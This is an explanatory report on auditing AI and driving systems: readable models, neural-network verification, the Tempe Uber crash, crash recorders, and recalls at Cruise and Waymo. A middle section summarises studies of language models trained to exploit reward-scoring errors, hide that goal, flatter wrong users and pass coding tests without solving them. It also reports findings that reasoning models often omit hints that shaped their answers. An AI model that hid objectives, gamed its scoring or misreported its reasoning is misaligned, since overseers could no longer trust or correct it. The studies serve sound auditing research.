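In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their chances. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk. Testing the model on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, since the asthma patients among them had usually received intensive care too.

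The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern of lower risk for patients with asthma, and might have learned others that nobody knew about. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with a readable model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and some pairs of features. Doctors can therefore look at the contribution of asthma on its own. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but doctors could see this and correct that part of the model.

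In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use readable models wherever the stakes are high, instead of adding post-hoc explanations to unreadable ones. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to COMPAS, a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors.

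An algorithm found the rules by minimising

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This keeps the list short, but it is a poor criterion for safety. A rule for a sensor fault that occurs once in a million cases could never reduce errors by that much, so the algorithm would leave it out. The developer would have to give such cases more weight or add the rule by hand.

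Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed mistakes in the data. She also argues that a limited amount of data usually fits many models about equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes a readable one. This is plausible, but she presents it as a theory, and finding the readable model can be a very hard computing problem.

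Critics can reply that most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables in which each column already means something, like age or prior offences. Even on such data, the pneumonia researchers' network was clearly more accurate than the simple model they chose instead. For images, Rudin agrees that deep learning has large advantages and that readability is hard to define. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles one prototype and its throat another. The network actually uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from.

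But the network also learns its own measure of similarity. If a braking system matched the back of a stopped car to a prototype of a car with its hazard lights on, the auditor would see the match but not whether the lights or the car's shape had produced it. For cars, it may be more practical to make only part of the system readable. In the Mach-E, the software that calculated the confidence value is hard to inspect, but anyone can read the rule that emergency braking requires a value of 5.

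Readable models take more computing and expert time to build, and a company can't easily keep charging for predictions once customers can read the model. Rudin therefore suggests banning unreadable models for some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder suggestion is to make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An auditor could ask for these figures without a new law, and a company that never tried a readable model would have to admit it.

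### Proving a property for every input

In formal verification, the auditor states a property in the form "for all inputs in this region, the output satisfies this condition", and a program called a verifier tries to prove it. The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. This doesn't require anyone to understand the network. For the speed rule, the property "cruise control slows for a stationary vehicle at every speed up to 80 mph" has a counterexample at 72 mph.

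Take a network with one input x and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and suppose the property is that y ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier can immediately conclude that y ≤ 2, which isn't enough. It then splits the problem at x = 0. Above 0 the second term vanishes and y = x, which is at most 1. Below 0 the first term vanishes and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Two cases have now covered infinitely many inputs.

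Terms like max(0, x) are called ReLUs, and each can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. Its algorithm postpones splitting ReLUs into separate cases and does so only when necessary. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often needed no splitting.

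They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or a report that there is no conflict.

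Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the networks that they never report "no conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Other results were less tidy:

- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold (lower scores are better). The algorithm proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four.
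- In a similar situation, "no conflict" should never be the worst option. This failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice.
- After a "weak left", with a large vertical separation, one network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. The algorithm found an input where it did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had shown this discrepancy too, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

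The failures on 35 networks show that a counterexample may come from a mistake in the property rather than a fault in the network. A proof also covers only the network, and Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that aircraft following its advice avoid each other. They used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers and could make a proof wrong. Their checks reduce that risk but don't eliminate it.

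### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The winner often needed only about two seconds. Its results on a selection of tasks were:

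| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power flow in an electrical grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classification (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
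| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network can be verified. The largest network in the table was easier to verify than one about 2,000 times smaller. The type of network also matters, since transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and so does the region of inputs the proof must cover. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain that the VGG-16 questions concern changes to a given photo, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof that changing one pixel can't change the label of one photo does not show that a car will detect stopped vehicles at night.

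The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for cars because no tool proved any of the properties. But these networks were unusual in that most of their weights were restricted to +1 or −1 to save energy.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but accuracy falls when the guarantees must cover larger input changes. One network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% would stay correct under such changes. The same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5% would stay correct.

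The hardest step may be writing the property to be checked. Nobody can list the pixel values of "all images of a stopped car at night". One of the competition's tasks avoids this by using a second network to generate the images from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network, and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winner settled 20 of 21 such questions and found counterexamples for 12 of them. A proof of this kind covers only the images the generator can produce, so an auditor would have to check that these include wet roads, glare and unlit cars.

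Verifiers are software and contain bugs. The tool in fourth place gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than the winner. But Kaulen and colleagues note that the winning tool's team designed this task and removed most properties with known counterexamples, so the task may not expose faulty verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" every time would also have scored 100%, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

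An auditor should therefore run two independent verifiers or, better, ask for a proof that a separate program can check. The competition's organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Building a second verifier is getting easier. Two researchers had an AI coding agent write the runner-up over two months, and it gave no wrong answers.

### Which inputs were enough for the decision

The same technique can explain a single decision by finding an abductive explanation, which is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. No value can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee.

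Suppose a car has three yes-or-no inputs. It brakes if the radar or the camera detects an obstacle, unless the driver is pressing the accelerator. Both sensors detect an obstacle, the driver isn't pressing the accelerator, and the car brakes. There are two abductive explanations:

- The radar detected an obstacle and the driver was not pressing the accelerator.
- The camera detected an obstacle and the driver was not pressing the accelerator.

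The radar's detection alone doesn't explain why the car braked, because the car would not have braked if the driver had been pressing the accelerator. If the driver had been pressing it while both sensors detected the obstacle, the pressed accelerator would have been the only explanation for the car not braking.

An explanation can be a set of input values that guarantees the decision, like an anchor without exceptions. A verifier can prove that no combination of the remaining inputs changes the decision. The search for such a set starts with all the input values and tries to free them one at a time. If the decision still can't change, the value stays free, and otherwise it goes back into the set. This takes one proof per input value, so five for an ACAS Xu decision and 150,528 for a VGG-16 photo. The proofs also become harder as more values are free to vary.

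The order in which the verifier tries the inputs determines which explanation it finds. A company that wanted to draw attention away from its camera could report only the explanation about the radar. The auditor should ask for all the explanations or choose the order of the inputs.

### Searching a model's internal values

A verifier can only prove a property that someone has stated in advance. When nobody can state the property, researchers can look inside the model for behaviour that nobody specified. Some have tested whether such searches work by planting a fault and asking others to find it.

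Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* points out that the three successful teams had access to the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries.

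The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal values down into features, many of which people can label by looking at the texts that activate them. The game doesn't show which of these methods mattered most, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and four teams are too few to separate the effects.

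In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions agreed with users who were wrong, which would be dangerous in a medical assistant. Others wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

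The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had no access to the target model's internals. The tool had another model write many text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target's output was more likely to reveal what it had learned.

Tools that used the models' internals helped less, and their benefit depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, the tools made the results slightly worse. The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training. For these models,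 no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Sometimes the internals did provide the right clue. The agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation suggested what to ask about. For the model that cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder also showed relevant features, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think agents may make better use of the clues they see as they improve. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a strong model.

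These rates matter when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden fault. After a clean search with a method that finds 22% of such faults, the chance is still 44%. With a method that finds 87%, roughly the best result on the easiest models, the chance falls to 12%. The auditor doesn't know which rate applies. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed during ordinary training.

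Both studies used language models, whose features are relatively easy to describe in words. A carmaker could run the same game with a vision network. One team would train several versions, some of which rely on hazard lights, and another team would try to identify which ones do. The auditor would then at least have a detection rate for faults of that kind.

### Reasons that a model writes itself

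Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some driving and medical models now do too. An auditor can read a reason such as "slowing down because of the stopped car ahead" without special tools, but reading it doesn't show whether it influenced the decision.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. If 60 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 42 of them, the faithfulness rate is 70%.

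*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, from nine model families. Their rates differed by as much as 50 percentage points, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models mentioned hints in the question's metadata in 69.9% of cases, which was in the middle of the range across hint types. The rate at which models mentioned using a hint varied more between types than the rate at which hints changed their answers. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will mention the factors that influence it most.

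These rates may be too low, because reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. But a model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. The tests also use exam-style questions with an obvious planted cue, whereas a driving model's decision may depend on many small cues at once.

An auditor of a driving model can run a similar experiment in a simulator. If the model's written reason for slowing is a stopped car, the auditor removes the car and checks whether the model still slows. The auditor can also change the written reason while keeping the scene the same. If the driving stays the same across these changes, the text probably had little influence on the decision. If the model produces the text only after it has chosen an action, the text can't have influenced that action.

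### Guarantees, models and costs

| Approach | What it guarantees | Suitable models | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The auditor sees the actual rule, which may still be a bad one | Models with a few meaningful inputs, or the readable part of a larger system | Expert time and sometimes accuracy |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every input in a region, if the verifier is correct | Small networks, or some large ones in very small regions | Writing the property, and computing time that can grow exponentially |
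| Search of internal values | Nothing, but it can suggest what to test | Networks whose internals the auditor can access | Deep access, skilled work and false leads |
| Written reasons | Nothing without further experiments | Models that generate text | Very little to obtain, but more to check |

The two approaches that offer a guarantee work best on models that are small or have few inputs, and developers choose a model's size and inputs long before an audit. ACAS Xu was suitable for verification because each network had five inputs with a clear physical meaning. For a system that takes camera images, the developer could have the image network pass a few measured quantities, such as distance and speed, to a separate small network or written rule that decides whether to brake. An auditor could then read or verify the braking logic and devote most of the testing to whether the image network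 measures those quantities correctly.

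## What must be recorded to explain an accident?

To explain a particular crash, even an auditor who can read the car's braking logic needs to know which measurements reached it. The car has to store those measurements at the time, because nobody can recover them later. One of the best-documented examples is the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

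At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs from the logs how the system classified her and where it predicted she would go.

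| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
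| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It predicted that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only from a person's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

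With 1.2 seconds left, avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. The operator got no alert during that second. If the system still could not avoid a crash within its braking limit after the delay, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber chose this design because, like Ford with its 65 mph rule, it was concerned about unnecessary braking. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

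The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

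### Where the explanation came from

Investigators reached these findings without a post-hoc explanation method. The logs recorded the sequence of classifications, and Uber's description of its design explained why each change mattered. Neither source could show why Uber had put such a system on the road with so little to compensate for its weaknesses, so the NTSB also needed company records and interviews.

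Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely met them, and Uber trained operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

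The report doesn't explain why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A feature attribution might have suggested an answer, and an engineer would need one to improve the classifier. The NTSB instead treated misclassification as an expected weakness of an experimental system and asked what should have protected the pedestrian when it happened. I think that question was more useful for preventing another death, because Uber could stop discarding tracking history without knowing why the classifier had failed.

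### What EASA asks applicants to record

Uber's car recorded so much partly because engineers used the data to develop the system. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for comparable records from aviation systems in everyday service. Such a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the operating domain, its outputs stay within their performance limits and its confidence is high enough. The results should be part of the recorded data (objective EXP-08). EASA also asks for the means to record, and later retrieve, whatever is needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user (EXP-09).

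EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. An airline can check that it is using the system safely, a manufacturer can look for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators can reconstruct an accident. Only the investigators need a crash-protected recorder, though one recorder may serve several purposes.

The record of an accident should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, identify unexpected behaviour, and find when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down. This may mean recording voices, or images of people at their workstations. Uber's inward-facing camera made a similar recording. An airborne system also needs memory that survives a crash. Any recorder must hold its data for long periods without power, and investigators should get the tools and documents to decode that data. The San Antonio Mach-E met neither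 of these last two requirements, because its module was empty and the decryption tool was hard to get.

EASA wants recording to start automatically before or when the system begins operating, and to stop when or after the system stops. This leaves a gap because recording may end at the same moment as the system. In the Tempe crash, the operator switched the system off by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so a recorder that stopped then would have missed the collision. On a large aircraft, the ordinary flight recorders would keep running. A car's automation recorder should continue for some time after a human takes over.

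### Recorders in cars

Cars can have two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. A driving-mode recorder, officially called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), logs what the automation was doing. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that this log helps investigators determine who was responsible for driving and whether the system followed the correct fallback procedure. UN rules already cover event data recorders in cars and heavy vehicles, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping covers driving-mode recorders, according to a status report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

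A broader UN regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported its approval in June, but countries have six months from July 30 to object, according to the formal notice (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder is meant to log the time of events such as switching the automation on or off, leaving the operating domain and starting a fallback manoeuvre. When an event such as a collision triggers it, it is also meant to store continuous data on the vehicle's movement and its sensors. A proposed amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

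A recording of the last seven seconds before the Tempe crash would have included every classification the system made, but not the pattern of the operator's behaviour. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

The United States takes part in a parallel set of global rules. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft of these rules also includes a DSSAD but sets no quantitative performance requirements. One of its general requirements is that the automated system must not cause a collision. In January 2026, the US representative announced that her country would publish the draft for comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules don't bind carmakers until a country adopts them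 in its own law.

The US federal rule on event recorders doesn't require carmakers to install one, but it sets the minimum data that an installed recorder must capture. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule extending the pre-crash data from 5 seconds at two readings per second to 20 seconds at ten readings per second. A 2012 California law requires autonomous vehicles to have a separate mechanism that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

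A recorder that depends on a trigger can also miss the event. Volvo's airbag module counted a drop of 7 mph within one second as a sudden deceleration. In Tempe, the SUV slowed only from 39 mph just before it hit the woman to 37 mph 0.7 seconds afterwards. A threshold designed for collisions between cars may not detect a collision with a pedestrian. Near misses are even harder to detect, and UN experts have not yet agreed on how to define them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) shows that the experts had also left fire-resistant storage unresolved in February.

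### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. EASA's wording differs mainly in that it concentrates on inputs, outputs and interactions rather than internal states. In Tempe, the most informative entries were records of internal states. The car's speed and braking alone would have shown that it failed to react, but not that it kept restarting its tracking.

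*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", a component that checks planned actions against ethical rules. According to the paper, the recorded states should let an investigator find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for written rules, but a learned network's internal values are mostly unreadable lists of numbers that explain nothing until someone analyses them. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often, how long to keep it and how to protect privacy.

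*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) develops the proposal into a draft open standard. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tests such a recorder in a staged accident. One volunteer wore the exoskeleton, and others played witnesses and investigators. The investigators compared the testimony with the logged data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. A staged accident can show whether the procedure is workable, but its participants have no liability to avoid, as people in a real accident might.

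### Running a decision again

The NTSB watched a playback of the sensor data, which shows what the car recorded. A stricter test is to run the original software on the original inputs and see whether it makes the same decision. For a learned model, the record then has to include:

- The raw inputs, with the time and order in which they reached the software. If the system remembers earlier inputs, the record must also include its memory at the start. Rerunning the last second of Tempe without the preceding tracking data could give a different result.
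- The exact weights and code. The Tempe SUV ran software version 2018.071.3p1. The car itself only needs to store the version number and a hash, provided the company keeps a full copy.
- The configuration, including maps, thresholds and which functions were switched off.
- The random seeds, if any part of the software uses chance, for example to generate possible routes.
- The hardware and its behaviour, including the type of processor, the versions of its software libraries, and any delays or dropped images.
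- The human actions, such as steering, pedal and button inputs, with their times. Gaze and alerts belong here too if they affect the system.

The configuration can matter as much as the model. Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. From the recorded speeds, I calculate that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under both limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Both figures ignore any delay in the brakes. Removing the one-second suppression would therefore have achieved little without also raising the build-up limit.

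Hardware matters because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary between runs. The differences are normally tiny, but they could change a borderline object's label from "vehicle" to "other", which in Uber's software would have erased the object's tracking history.

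Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the computation. If the car didn't use a fixed order, an investigator should rerun the decision many times and report how often each result occurs.

Once a rerun reproduces the recorded outputs, the investigator can change one thing, such as keeping the tracking history. But as soon as the altered software brakes earlier than the car did, the recorded images stop matching what the cameras would have recorded. From then on the test is a simulation, and its result depends on its assumptions. Volvo simulated how its own braking system, which was disabled during the crash, would have responded to 20 versions of the woman's path. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, but Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed. Uber found that its September 2018 software would have prevented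 the crash. That version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which of them was responsible.

### Why the record is selective

The Tempe SUV had eleven cameras in its driving system and spent about 39 minutes on public roads. Suppose each camera took 30 pictures a second, with two million pixels and three bytes per pixel. Together they would have produced

11 × 30 × 2,000,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 2 gigabytes per second

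The table compares this with the same video compressed to a hundredth of its size, and with a list of 50 detected objects recorded ten times a second at 100 bytes per object. All the inputs are assumptions except the number of cameras and the length of the trip.

| What the car keeps | 14 seconds | The 39-minute trip | A year, at one hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 28 GB | 4.6 TB | 2,600 TB |
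| Compressed video | 0.3 GB | 46 GB | 26 TB |
| Detected objects | 0.7 MB | 117 MB | 66 GB |

Keeping every raw image from every car is impractical. Compressed video is manageable for a trip, but the compression alters the pixels, so a network that saw raw images might produce different outputs on the compressed ones. The object list is small enough to keep for months, and it would have revealed Uber's tracking problem, but nobody can rerun the classifier from it.

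A sensible compromise is to overwrite raw data continuously, saving a short window when something happens, and to keep the object list and human actions for much longer. The triggers for saving the window should include hard braking, a human takeover and a sudden change in what the system has detected. In Philadelphia, nobody braked before the impact and none of these triggers would have saved much from that period, so the window has to reach back several seconds.

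Industry objects to the cost of even selective records. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring non-essential data could inflate cloud storage costs. Carmakers also opposed recording event data ten times a second instead of twice, but regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents, and the higher rate prevailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The cost argument is reasonable for raw video of every trip, but much weaker for object lists and short recordings around the time of a crash.

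### Who holds the records

In Tempe, most of the evidence about the automation came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied the data summary and the playback, and employees of Uber and Volvo belonged to the group that established the facts. Investigators could check part of Uber's data by comparing the car's movements in it with those in Volvo's own modules, and the two agreed. The streaming records came from companies with no stake in the crash. However, nobody outside Uber had an independent copy of the classifications.

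A complete record is of little use if the company doesn't disclose it properly. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the taxi's cameras recorded the dragging.

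Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to rely on the full video to inform the regulators. Poor internet connections hampered playback in some meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging, although they knew about it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it the pullover and that it had learned of it from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

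Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA. In 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

The permit suspension probably hurt Cruise more than either payment, but it depended on a regulator finding out what was missing. An investigator should therefore ask for the original files, not a screening, and for a list of everything the car recorded from well before the first impact until it finally came to rest. A hash deposited with the regulator on the day of the crash would show whether anyone had altered a file later. The hash wouldn't reveal a file that the company never listed, so the car should also number its recordings in sequence to make a missing one noticeable.

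## How long does an audit stay valid?

The NTSB's account of the Philadelphia crash will still be true in ten years, because it describes one car on one night. A finding about what other Mach-Es will do is a prediction, and it holds only while those cars, their drivers and their roads stay close enough to the ones the investigators examined. Some rules limit how long an audit counts. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year (Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*), though a system can change long before then.

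### How a system stops being the audited one

| Change | What happens | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Declared update | The developer releases new code or settings | A new version number and perhaps release notes |
| Retraining | The developer fits the network to new data | A new version number, if the developer assigns one |
| Silent change by a supplier | A supplier alters or replaces a component that the operator doesn't control | The old name |
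| Drift in the inputs | Roads, patients or electrical loads change while the software stays the same | Unusual inputs, if someone compares them with the old ones |
| Changed use | Drivers, operators or staff behave differently | Nothing, unless someone watches the people |

Declared updates are the easiest to notice, but release notes describe what the developers meant to change and may not cover everything that changed. Retraining is harder to judge because it can alter every weight in a network at once, which leaves no short list of changes to inspect. The last two kinds of change do not alter the software. The COVID-19 networks did much worse on Spanish X-rays, and Uber changed its test system considerably when it cut the crew from two people to one.

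### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

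An auditor who examined the anti-blocking feature before August could have correctly found nothing wrong with it. According to Waymo, the feature had been there all along and caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed, so a list of changed components would not have included it.

Waymo dates the first known event to September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On November 24 the regulator was still asking Waymo by email whether it had implemented a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 10 Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 citations and no collisions.

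The incidents continued. The Austin school district had video of a Waymo on December 1 passing a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

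On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, quotes the regulator's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

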